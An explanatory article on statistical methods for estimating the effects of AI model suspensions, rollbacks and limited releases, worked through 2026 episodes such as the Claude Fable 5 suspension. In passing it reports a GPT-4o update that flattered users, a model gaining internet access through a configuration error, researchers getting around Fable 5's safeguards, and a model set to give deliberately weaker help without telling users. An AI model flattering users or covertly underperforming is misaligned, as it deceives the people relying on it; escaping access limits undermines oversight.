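# Measuring the real effects of AI deployment pauses and access restrictions

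## What is restricted, and what an effect is

A restriction on an AI system is any step that removes or limits access to it, for a time or for some users. Many of the best-known AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on servers that their developers control, and people use them over the internet. A developer can therefore switch a model off for everyone within hours, and a government can order it to. People soon claim that the step caused large financial losses, stopped an attack or changed nothing. These are claims about cause and effect. Economists and epidemiologists have long tested similar claims about new laws, strikes and school closures, and most of their methods also work for AI restrictions. But AI restrictions are hard to study this way because they tend to be short and sudden and to leave little public data.

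### Kinds of restriction

A national ban cuts off one country, as when Italy went without ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 after its data-protection authority intervened. A worldwide suspension cuts off everyone. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers because a US order barred foreign nationals from using them (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). A rollback keeps the product available but replaces the newest version of the model with an older one. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, found that the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it on 28 April (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

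An unplanned outage, such as the fault that disrupted ChatGPT for much of 10 June 2025, also removes access, so it should be measured with the others even though nobody chose it. Pausing or delaying training takes nothing from users on the day. Any effect on them comes months afterwards, through the delayed release of a model. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and resumed on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic delayed the start of training that November by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

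The last kind of restriction is the limited release, in which the developer withholds a new model from most people from the start. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders could repair their code before attackers got comparable models (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and had no plan to make this model generally available. On 2 June, it extended the offer to about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries and chosen because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack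 could affect more than 100 million people. In October, it began moving the members into one tier of a wider programme to which security professionals can apply.

Google's limited release was much shorter, at 13 days. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the company's new model on 30 September 2026. The first users were selected cyber defenders, who got access through Google's Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). The US government also had early access, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News). Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, expected subscribers to Google's most expensive plan to get access next, with no date beyond "soon". On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and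 consumers, as announced in a second post by Kavukcuoglu.

Before a suspension, researchers can study how people work with the model they are about to lose. The effects of a limited release are harder to measure in this respect because most people have never had the model, so there is no earlier period of access to study.

### The outcome nobody observes

The effect of a restriction is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in the same place and period without it (the counterfactual). Statisticians write this as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome if the restriction applies and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. These are called "potential outcomes", and only one of them occurs for any given person, firm or country.

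The table gives invented counts of the bug fixes that four software teams each ship in a week. It shows each team's count for the same week both with and without the restriction, which no real dataset can do.

| Team | Fixes with access, Y(0) | Fixes without access, Y(1) | Effect of losing access | What really happens | Fixes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | −10 | loses access | 40 |
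| B | 30 | 30 | 0 | loses access | 30 |
| C | 20 | 18 | −2 | keeps access | 20 |
| D | 24 | 20 | −4 | keeps access | 24 |

Teams A and B are the affected group, and losing the model reduces their output by an average of five fixes a week. A researcher sees only the last two columns, where the teams without the model average 35 fixes and the teams with it average 22. The difference of 13 is the sum of the true effect on A and B, which is −5, and a difference of 18 that is unrelated to the restriction and is usually called selection bias. The 18 arises because A and B would have averaged 40 with the model, while C and D average 22. Attributing the full 13 to the restriction would lead to the false conclusion that losing the model *raised* output.

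This problem is severe for Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. Measuring the project's effect also requires an estimate of how many flaws the same organisations would have found in those weeks with older models, ordinary tools and their own staff. That is hard to estimate from organisations outside the programme, because Anthropic chose the members for the importance of their code. With Argon, the vetted defenders got a version without the usual guardrails, according to Kovacs, so a comparison between them and the public after 13 October would mix the effect of having the model early with the effect of having a less restricted one.

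### What a lottery would do

Random assignment removes selection bias. Suppose a lottery picks which two of the four teams lose the model. If A and B lose it, the comparison gives +13, as before. If C and D lose it, the comparison gives −21. The other four possible pairs give +5, +2, −10 and −13. The average of the six results is −4, which is the average effect across all four teams. The method is therefore right on average, but with only four teams a single draw can be far off and even have the wrong sign. With several hundred teams, most possible results would be close to the true average, and the researcher could calculate how close.

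Researchers run trials of this kind on AI tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the most direct attempt so far to set rules for them, defines such a trial as one that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on a given outcome. It also lists problems that can spoil a trial even when the random assignment was fair. People in the group without access may use a model anyway, the developer may update the model halfway through, and people with access may pass on what they got from it to colleagues in the same team. This last problem is a spillover, an effect on people whom the assignment was not meant to touch. The guidelines' remedies include assigning whole teams where colleagues influence one another, fixing the model version, and checking who actually used what. All three problems also arise, and are usually worse, when a real restriction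 takes the place of a trial.

Real restrictions are almost never assigned at random. A regulator's order applies to everyone in its jurisdiction. A developer that thinks a model version is harmful has a strong reason to withdraw it from all users at once, and leaving it with a random half would be hard to defend. A limited release is meant for chosen recipients. Even outages are not quite random, because heavy demand can cause them on days when users are unusually busy.

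The remaining option is a quasi-experiment, which estimates the effect of a change that nobody randomised by using a substitute for the counterfactual. The substitute may be the affected group's own past or a comparison group that kept access. Each choice rests on an assumption, for instance that Italian firms would have continued to develop like French ones if ChatGPT had stayed available in Italy. Researchers can use evidence from before the restriction to make such an assumption more or less believable, but they can't prove it, because it concerns an outcome that did not occur. Much of the disagreement over any particular estimate is about this assumption.

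### "Did the pause work?"

Researchers have to decide which effect they want to estimate before they can look for a counterfactual. That exact quantity is called the estimand, and defining it means stating what is having the effect, on whom, on which outcome, and over which period. The question "Did the pause work?" specifies none of these and could refer to at least four different effects.

One question is how much a restriction reduces use of the model. After a worldwide shutdown the answer is close to trivial, but after a national ban it depends on how many people circumvent the ban, perhaps through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country. A second question is how the restriction affects users' output, and most claims about cost belong here. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against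 proxies, such as speed, that are easy to score but miss the thing of interest. If programmers submit fewer lines of code during an outage, they may or may not be producing less working software.

A restriction can also reduce misuse by preventing frauds or break-ins. This effect matters most for restrictions made on security grounds, but it is also the hardest to observe, because attackers hide what they do and can switch to another model. The last effect is on the developer's own progress, which is usually what people mean when they argue about halts in training. This effect appears over months, in the date and quality of the next model, and has little to do with what users do in a given week.

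A restriction's effect can differ depending on which outcome is measured. A ban could cut use by half without changing output or misuse, which would satisfy a regulator who wanted compliance but not one who wanted fewer crimes.

It is easy to overlook exactly what a restriction removed and what users still had. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, users went back to an earlier version, so the episode only allows a comparison between two versions of one model. During the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic left all its other models running. A study of that suspension estimates the effect of losing two models while many others remain available, and its result should not be quoted as the value of AI to the economy. The estimate also depends on the period studied. On the first day people are still looking for alternatives, and by the third week many will have found one, so a correct estimate for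 the first day may be several times the correct estimate for the month.

### Being subject to a restriction, and really stopping

The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being subject to the restriction, whether or not it changed what a person used. The term comes from medicine, where trials count patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they never took the drug. When a restriction applies to a whole country, this effect covers everyone there, including people who had never opened the model, so it can be far smaller than the effect on people who stopped using it.

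Suppose that 5% of an economy's output depends on a model, and that this part falls by 20% when the model disappears. Total output then falls by 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. If half the users find a substitute that serves them just as well, the total falls by 0.5%. This shrinkage is often called dilution. The total also falls by 0.5% if half the users find no substitute but simply carry on with the restricted model through a VPN, and yet the two cases mean different things:

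| What users do | Fall in total output | Average fall among those who stopped using the model |
|---|---|---|
| All stop, and nobody has a substitute | 1% | 20% |
| All stop, and half move to an equally good substitute | 0.5% | 10% |
| Half carry on through a VPN, and the rest have no substitute | 0.5% | 20% |

A finance ministry that wants to know what a ban cost the country should use the intention-to-treat effect, which includes substitution and circumvention because they are part of what the ban does. Someone who wants to know how much the model helps its users needs the last column, which is the total effect divided by the share of output from people who actually stopped using the model. In the VPN case, that share is 2.5%, and dividing 0.5% by 2.5% gives the 20%.

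The division assumes that the restriction had no effect on anybody else, including VPN users and firms that never used the model. Dividing by 0.025 also multiplies both the estimate and its error by 40, so an uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points in the national total becomes 12 points in the effect per user. A small change in a total is therefore weak evidence that the model was useless to the people who relied on it. The reverse error is just as common: applying a large gain from a trial among heavy users to a whole workforce, most of whom hardly used the system before the restriction.

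### Sparse aggregate data

Public data on these episodes usually cover few periods and only one affected unit, and they report totals instead of individual records. Totals cause the dilution just described, because a national figure combines heavy users with everyone else. They also don't distinguish people who switched to another model from people who used a VPN. With only one affected unit, Italy counts once, however many Italians used ChatGPT. If something else happened in Italy that April, such as a public holiday or a strike, adding more Italians to the sample would not average out its effect, because it hit the whole affected group together.

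The most obvious difficulty is that the data cover few periods. Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT provide about four data points in a weekly series and one in a monthly series. Google's limited release of Argon ran from a Wednesday to a Tuesday and contains one full Monday-to-Sunday week. Monthly data can't isolate it, because more than half of October came after the general release.

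## What was switched off, and what users turned to instead

Because there are so few data points, moving the start or end of a restriction by a few days can change a study's result. An evaluation therefore begins with a record of who lost which system, and when. This record takes some work to assemble even for the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, although Anthropic published a dated account of it.

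### Who lost what, and when

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and stop the main model from answering them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the US export-control directive against use by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 pm, according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon informed customers of Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, at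 9:26 pm, according to a second copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a first group of US organisations, made up of more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own products on 1 July. The cloud platforms followed quickly but unevenly. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a successful request at 15:50 Japan time on 1 July, the middle of the night in the United States. Two other ways of reaching the model through Bedrock failed that day. Amazon was also running it from a different set of data centres than in June.

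GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects and sells the coding assistant Copilot, also suspended Fable 5 on 12 June. It announced the model's return on 1 July in a post that traeai (2026) reproduced.

| Who | Lost | Off from | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Anthropic's own products | Fable 5 | Evening of 12 June | 1 July, with a cap for subscribers |
| Copilot customers who had the model enabled | Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July |
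| Amazon Bedrock customers | Fable 5 | Evening of 12 June | 1 July by some routes |
| More than 100 US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | Evening of 12 June | From 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners, including those abroad | Mythos 5 | Evening of 12 June | Not yet on 30 June |

Most users of Fable 5 therefore went without it for 18 full days. It is hard to say exactly who was affected. GitHub was rolling the model out gradually, and for business customers it stayed off until an administrator enabled it, so many Copilot users had never had access before it was withdrawn. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure counts everyone who could have opened it. An intention-to-treat effect for that whole group would be heavily diluted by people who never used the model.

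The government aimed the order at foreign nationals, but it also caused losses for US citizens, and a study of the order's harm should include them.

### Three days of use

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 a little over three days after its public release, and that period didn't include a weekend. People were still trying the model out, so nobody knows how they would have used it once it was familiar.

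*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best evidence on how unusual the three release days were. It tracks the public GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 before the shutdown. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line to a pull request that names the model. This line appeared in 16.5% of the developers' pull requests during the release days and in 6.7% during the suspension, the same share as before the launch. Among pull requests with the line, 82% named Fable 5 in the release days, 0.9% during the suspension and 27% in the two weeks after 1 July.

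The drop from 82% to 27% does not show that the suspension drove most users away. Hua selected developers because they had used Fable 5 in those three days, which guaranteed a high share at the start, and some of them would have gone back to other models anyway. Reviewers were already recommending other models for some work. *Fable, Disabled* (Shipper, 2026) repeated the advice of Every, a technology newsletter, to save Fable 5 for long and complex tasks and use GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best public model, for the rest.

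At launch, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans at no extra cost only until 22 June. From 23 June, subscribers were to pay for it with usage credits, unless the company found enough computing capacity to extend the offer. So for the last eight days of the 18-day suspension, subscribers may have lost only the option to pay extra for the model. A study that assumes they would otherwise have had it at no extra cost until 1 July may overstate their loss.

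The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an estimate. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) measured the ban's effect on Anthropic's traffic using weekly data from OpenRouter, a gateway through which developers reach many companies' models. That traffic fell 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the week of 9–15 June to 5.63 trillion in the week of 23–29 June. But Fable 5 launched during the first of those weeks and was available for four days of it. In the week before the launch, Anthropic had 19.1% of OpenRouter's total of about 24 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.6 trillion. Compared with that week, its traffic in late June was more than a fifth higher. Neither week is a good estimate of what late June would have looked like with Fable 5 available, because OpenRouter's total traffic was growing and the launch week was exceptional.

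### A different product in July

Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get around the model's safeguards. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Their complaints are consistent with what Anthropic had announced, but they don't show how much worse the model had become.

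The terms of access also changed repeatedly. At first, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 until 7 July. Anthropic then moved the deadline to 12 July (Android Authority, 2026) and again to 19 July (Willison, 2026). From 20 July, it included the model permanently in its more expensive plans, still at half of the limits (Willison, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, 2026).

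A researcher can therefore estimate two different effects, one from losing the June product and one from gaining the July product. Hua calculated both for the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged into the project within seven days. From the release days alone, Hua estimated that working with Fable 5 raised a pull request's chance of merging by 0.8 percentage points. From the weeks after the return alone, the estimate was 8.5 points. The margins of error (−4.6 to +6.2 and −6.3 to +23.4) are so wide that the difference between the estimates may be due to chance. Hua's headline result averages the two phases, which makes it more precise, but it mixes two versions of the product under two sets of terms.

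### False dates

Several websites wrongly reported that the models had returned. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Regulation News Today* (2026) reported that both had come back around 18 June with identity checks and location limits. It cited an Anthropic announcement but noted that the link was broken. The site withdrew the claim on 22 June in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026), but the error had already spread. corsummit (2026) also dated the shutdown from 12 to 18 June. Compare the Cloud's *Claude Fable 5 led AI model conversations on X in Q2 2026* (2026), which reviewed the whole quarter, still described a shutdown of "several days" that ended with new identity checks. Other sources dated the return too late. *Quantitative Analysis* put it on 3 July, and TheNote's *Claude Fable 5 Global Access Restored* (2026) put it on 5 July.

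Suppose the shutdown lowered some daily outcome by 7 units while it lasted. A study that used 18 June as the end date might compare 13–18 June with 19 June to 2 July. Fable 5 was off for 12 of those 14 later days, so the average for the supposedly normal period would be 6 units too low. The estimated effect would be 1 unit instead of 7.

Machine-readable outage logs can also mislead researchers about when an outage began or ended. The history kept by IsDown (2026) lists the suspension at 00:50 UTC under 12 June, but it happened at 00:50 UTC on 13 June. Taken literally, the entry puts the shutdown some 20 hours before the government's order. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify, a web-hosting company whose customers had reached Fable 5 through its AI gateway, opened an incident on 13 June and marked it "resolved" on 15 June. The model was still off at that point, but a program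 that collected outage lengths would store this one as two days and one hour.

Even with correct dates, it can be unclear whether work was done before or after access changed. A pull request that a developer opens an hour after a shutdown may contain code written the day before. Hua therefore excluded the rest of 12 June, the following weekend and the day access returned.

### Other events in the same weeks

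During the 18-day suspension, on 16 June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a cheap coding model with downloadable weights, which took 6.7% of OpenRouter's traffic by the end of the month. *Quantitative Analysis* attributes most of Anthropic's lost share to GLM-5.2 and credits the ban with allowing the model to gain it. The article's own daily figures make the ban's role doubtful. In the three days after the shutdown, traffic to the older GLM-5.1 was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, below its usual 63 billion. It jumped to 231 billion only on the day that Z.ai announced the new model. Many developers would presumably have tried GLM-5.2 that week without the ban. The ban may have made more of them try it or stay with it, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the ban's effect from that of the release.

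The substitutes were also unreliable at times. Opus 4.8 and four other Claude models had elevated error rates for 90 minutes on 22 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic's Claude Recovers After 90-Minute Multi-Model Outage* (2026). The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported another fault the next day. Anyone who measures productivity during the suspension will attribute the effects of these failures to it, unless a comparison group was equally affected. Other events can also distort measurements of what happened when access returned. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June, one day before Fable 5 came back, and the US holiday on 4 July fell in the first week of restored access.

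OpenAI's GPT-5.6 causes a subtler problem because it was also restricted. The US government required a preview of the new models' capabilities before OpenAI released them widely in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Willison judged the most capable of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to be in the same class as Fable 5. So in late June, users who had lost Fable 5 also lacked what might have been its closest substitute, which probably made their loss larger. In July, GPT-5.6 became widely available just as Fable 5 returned, and it drew users away, so Fable 5's use recovered less than it would have if only the suspension had ended.

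### Substitution

The most common response to losing a model is to use another one. During the suspension, 74.6% of the pull requests with a Claude line in Hua's sample named Opus 4.8. This model scored 10.8 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems taken from real projects, but the merge rate changed little. Relative to 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, the 297 developers had a merge rate 1.4 percentage points higher when they had access to Fable 5 than during the suspension, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. They did not open fewer pull requests during the suspension either, averaging 4.8 a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

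These results suggest that developers could switch to substitutes for ordinary coding with little loss. They are weaker evidence about difficult work, because merge rate is a lenient measure. The developers' merge rate was already about 93% before the launch, and in a sample that Hua examined more closely, the person who merged a pull request was its author 95% of the time. Code that took longer to write or needed more repair could still be merged.

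By contrast, the usage chart of Shipper, who runs Every, shows an even split between Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, before the ban and almost only Codex after it. The chart covers one person over two days, one of them a Saturday, so it doesn't show how common such switching was. Hua's data can't show this either. Of the 253 developers in the sample who opened any pull requests during the suspension, 169 opened none with a Claude line. They may have moved to Codex, worked without AI, or used Claude without the label. The 74.6% describes only work that visibly stayed with Claude.

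Substitution is part of the suspension's effect, so it doesn't bias estimates of that effect. But when the suspension is used to estimate how useful Fable 5 is compared with no AI, substitution biases the estimate towards zero, and the bias is larger when the substitute is closer to Fable 5. Hua's figure of 1.4 points is the difference between Fable 5 and what developers used in its place, mostly Opus 4.8.

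### Circumvention

Circumvention hardly mattered in June 2026 because Anthropic had turned the models off at the source, so a VPN could not restore access. During the suspension, 0.9% of labelled pull requests still named Fable 5, most likely because developers had begun that work earlier. A national ban, by contrast, leaves the model running elsewhere, and during Italy's ban some people reached ChatGPT through VPNs or the anonymising network Tor.

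Like substitution, circumvention pulls estimates of the model's usefulness towards zero, but it can inflate estimates of how far a ban reduces *use*. Suppose Italy and France each have 100 users. After a ban in Italy, 70 of the Italians stop and the other 30 connect through a server in France. A researcher who sorts users by where they appear to connect from would count 0 in Italy and 130 in France. Subtracting the French change (+30) from the Italian change (−100) gives a loss of 130 users, although only 70 people stopped.

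### Postponement and anticipation

Some work can wait until a model returns. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it cited a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had converted a very large body of code in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A firm planning such a job on 12 June had good reason to delay it for a few weeks, as long as it expected the model to return. Many people expected that. Shipper guessed that the ban would last a few days, and prediction markets in mid-June put the odds of Americans regaining access by 1 July at about 58–67%, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

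Postponement makes a temporary dip look like a lasting loss. A team that normally completes 10 large jobs a week might postpone two a week during a three-week suspension, completing 8, then catch up by completing 12 a week over the next three weeks. Comparing the suspension with the weeks before gives a loss of 2 jobs a week, and comparing it with the weeks after gives a loss of 4. Over the full six weeks, the team completes as many jobs as it would have without the suspension, though some are late. A study therefore needs to follow the outcome until users have caught up, and should expect more postponement when users are more confident that the model will return soon.

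Anthropic's revenue may have followed this pattern. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026), a news article posted to the Link mailing list, attributed slower revenue growth in June largely to the restriction and said growth had since rebounded. Delayed spending could explain the rebound, but so could new customers or the cheaper model that Anthropic launched in late July, and the article doesn't estimate what June's revenue would have been without the restriction. Hua's counts of pull requests show no dip and rebound, but they cover mostly small changes and could easily miss a few large projects that developers had postponed.

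Users who know that a restriction is coming can run their large jobs early and keep the results, even though they cannot stockpile a model that runs on someone else's servers. This anticipation raises the outcome in the weeks before the restriction and lowers it during the restriction, so comparing the two periods overstates the restriction's effect. Researchers can correct for this by taking the baseline from before the announcement, if they can tell when the news got out.

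Users had no time to increase their use before the June shutdown, because only three and a half hours passed between the government's letter and the notice on the status page. But the subscription deadlines were known in advance. From the first day, subscribers believed that their included access would end on 22 June, which gave them a reason to use Fable 5 heavily before then. The deadlines of 7, 12 and 19 July gave them the same reason after Fable 5 returned. Use in both periods when Fable 5 was available may therefore have been higher than it would have been under stable subscription terms.

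### Spillovers

Displaced users can crowd onto a rival's servers and slow them down, so the rival's existing customers get less done. A researcher who uses those customers as the comparison group will then underestimate the effect of the restriction, because it has hurt both groups. IsDown logged errors on Opus 4.8 starting 73 minutes after the suspension notice. These may be a sign of crowding, but the timing may also be a coincidence, since Opus 4.8 had produced similar errors earlier that week. The shutdown could even have helped Opus users by freeing computing capacity that Fable 5 had used.

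Hua considered this problem, since the comparison group consisted of Opus 4.8 users. Hua argues that slower service would have affected former Fable 5 users and existing Opus users alike, so subtracting one group's change from the other's cancels it out. This defence is sound for comparing the two models, but it is less useful for estimating the total harm from the suspension, because the subtraction also removes any harm to the thousands of existing Opus users.

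When the outcome is sales or market share, spillovers exaggerate the effect through the same double counting as with the VPN users. Each customer who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI lowers one company's figure and raises the other's, so comparing the two companies' growth counts that customer twice.

### Restrictions that users cannot see

Developers can also restrict a model without switching it off, by sending some requests to a weaker one. Fable 5 worked this way from the start. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic told users each time and reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate varied widely between kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of difficult tasks done through a computer's command line, one run in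 five fell back to Opus 4.8, according to Hua, and Fable 5's lead shrank to 1.6 points.

Rerouting makes the stronger model look less useful than it is. If a model would raise a score by 10 points and a fifth of its requests go to the older model, users gain only 8 points on average. Visible notices don't solve this for an outside researcher, who sees a pull request labelled "Fable 5" and can't tell which parts came from Opus 4.8.

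Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card, the safety document that accompanied the launch, that the model would give deliberately weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers objected within hours, and that on 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible. It did not announce an end to the limits themselves.

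A restriction on 0.03% of traffic will not show up in any national or company-wide average, but it could matter a great deal to the few people it targets. If all the affected requests came from AI researchers who produced 0.3% of the traffic, one in ten of their requests would get a weakened answer. That would seriously distort a study of how access to Fable 5 speeds up AI research, and the researchers taking part might report only that the model was poor at their kind of work.

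Secrecy removes some of the difficulties described above. People who don't know about a restriction can't switch models, postpone work or prepare for it, so any change in their results comes from the weaker answers alone. For much the same reason, medical researchers don't tell trial patients whether they received the drug, although those patients have agreed to take part. But outsiders can't date a hidden change, or even know it happened, until the company tells them. Hua faced this problem when a fault in Claude Code accidentally reduced the quality of two Opus models from 16 to 20 April 2026, just as developers were moving from one to the other. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April. Without that explanation, or the company's own logs of which system answered each request, the fault would have looked like an effect of the new model.

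## Comparing an outcome before, during and after

Once a study has the dates of a restriction, it needs an estimate of what would have happened without it, and the simplest basis for one is the affected group's own past. The crudest version subtracts the average before the restriction from the average during it. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards*, explain how this can give the wrong sign. They consider an organisation that introduces an AI system and sees better results afterwards. If results were already improving and would have risen further on the earlier trend, the system did harm even though the average rose. The same error can hide the harm caused by taking a system away.

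An interrupted time series avoids this error by projecting the outcome's earlier trend into the restricted period and comparing the projection with what happened. Epidemiologists use it to study laws that apply to everybody at once. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) applies it to Italy's ban on smoking in indoor public places, which began in January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital data, the paper estimates that the ban cut admissions for acute coronary events by 11%. The 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 14%. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

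### Segmented regression

The usual model fits one straight line before the restriction and another during it:

Y_t = a + b·t + c·D_t + d·(t − T0)·D_t + e_t

- Y_t is the outcome in period t, which may be a day, a week or a month.
- a is the height of the first line at t = 0, and b is its slope, the change per period before the restriction.
- T0 is the first restricted period. D_t is 0 before T0 and 1 from T0 onwards.
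- c is the immediate effect, the gap between the two lines at T0.
- d is the change in slope. It shows whether the effect grows or fades.
- e_t is the error, the part of the outcome that the lines leave unexplained.

Suppose a company ships 101, 100, 105, 107, 106 and 111 bug fixes in six successive weeks. It then loses access to its AI model and ships 101, 104, 109 and 116 in the next four. The averages are 105 and 107.5, so the crude comparison shows a gain of 2.5 fixes a week. The regression gives a = 98, b = 2, c = −12 and d = 3.

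| Week | Fixes shipped | Projection of the earlier line | Line fitted to the restricted weeks | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 101 | 112 | 100 | −12 |
| 8 | 104 | 114 | 105 | −9 |
| 9 | 109 | 116 | 110 | −6 |
| 10 | 116 | 118 | 115 | −3 |

The company loses 12 fixes in the first week, and the loss shrinks by three each week, as it might if staff were learning to use a substitute. The total loss over the four weeks is 30 fixes, or 7.5 a week. The standard error of that average (how far chance alone would typically move an estimate from the true value) is about 2.2 if the errors in different weeks are unrelated.

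The coefficient c is easy to misread because some studies multiply D_t by t instead of by (t − T0). The lines stay the same, but c then measures the gap between them at week 0, long before the restriction. In this example it would be −33, nearly three times the true first-week loss. Lopez Bernal and colleagues originally printed this version, but replaced it in a *Corrigendum* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2020) because it could mislead readers. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2024) shows that both versions give the same immediate effect if the researcher converts c, which here means calculating −33 + 3 × 7 = −12. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies*, a survey of 153 studies of drug use, found 60 that reported their model and interpreted its coefficients.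 Fifteen of those 60 got the immediate effect wrong because they left out this conversion.

A smaller version of the problem arises when T0 is the last period *before* the change. With T0 = 6, the example would give an effect of c = −15 for a week in which the company still had the model. In *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series*, nickchk simulated monthly unemployment data with a true jump of 10 percentage points and got 10.7 from the coefficient. The discrepancy is largest when the periods are long and the outcome changes steeply just after the event, as it is likely to when people are adapting to the loss of a model.

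Researchers also have to choose what shape of effect to model, such as a sudden drop, a gradual decline, a drop after a delay, or a drop that fades. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend choosing in advance, based on what is known about how the intervention works, because trying several shapes on the outcome data makes it more likely that one will fit a chance fluctuation. For the smoking ban, they assumed an immediate drop because earlier research suggested the acute risk from smoke disappears quickly. For a sudden AI suspension, a drop that fades is a reasonable first guess, since substitutes are available but take time to learn.

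### Forecasting from related series

A straight line uses only the outcome's own history. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, add other series that move with the outcome but are not affected by the intervention. Their model can combine a level that drifts a little each day, a repeating pattern such as the weekly cycle, and a weighted sum of the related series. The software estimates the weights from the period before the intervention, then uses the actual values of the related series during the intervention to estimate what the outcome would have been without it.

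The method is Bayesian, so it starts from rough probabilities for the unknown quantities and updates them with the data. For example, it initially assumes that most of the candidate series probably deserve a weight of zero. It produces many possible counterfactual paths. These spread out as the forecast gets further from the last day before the intervention, so the uncertainty grows with the length of the episode.

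Brodersen and colleagues, who worked at Google, checked the method against an experiment. An advertiser had run search advertisements for six weeks in 95 of 190 US regions, chosen at random. A conventional analysis of the experiment estimated that visits to the advertiser's website rose by between 19% and 22%. The researchers then combined the 95 regions, as if the advertiser had chosen a single place. Using the other regions as related series, they estimated an increase of 22%, with an interval from 13% to 30%. When they replaced those regions with Google searches for terms from the advertiser's industry, they estimated 21%, with an interval from 12% to 30%.

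The second test is more relevant to a worldwide AI suspension, which leaves no unaffected region for comparison. Its results are encouraging about bias but less so about precision. The intervals extended about nine points on each side, so the method would have missed a 5% effect. In the researchers' simulations, it missed a 1% effect about 90% of the time, even with six months of data after the intervention began.

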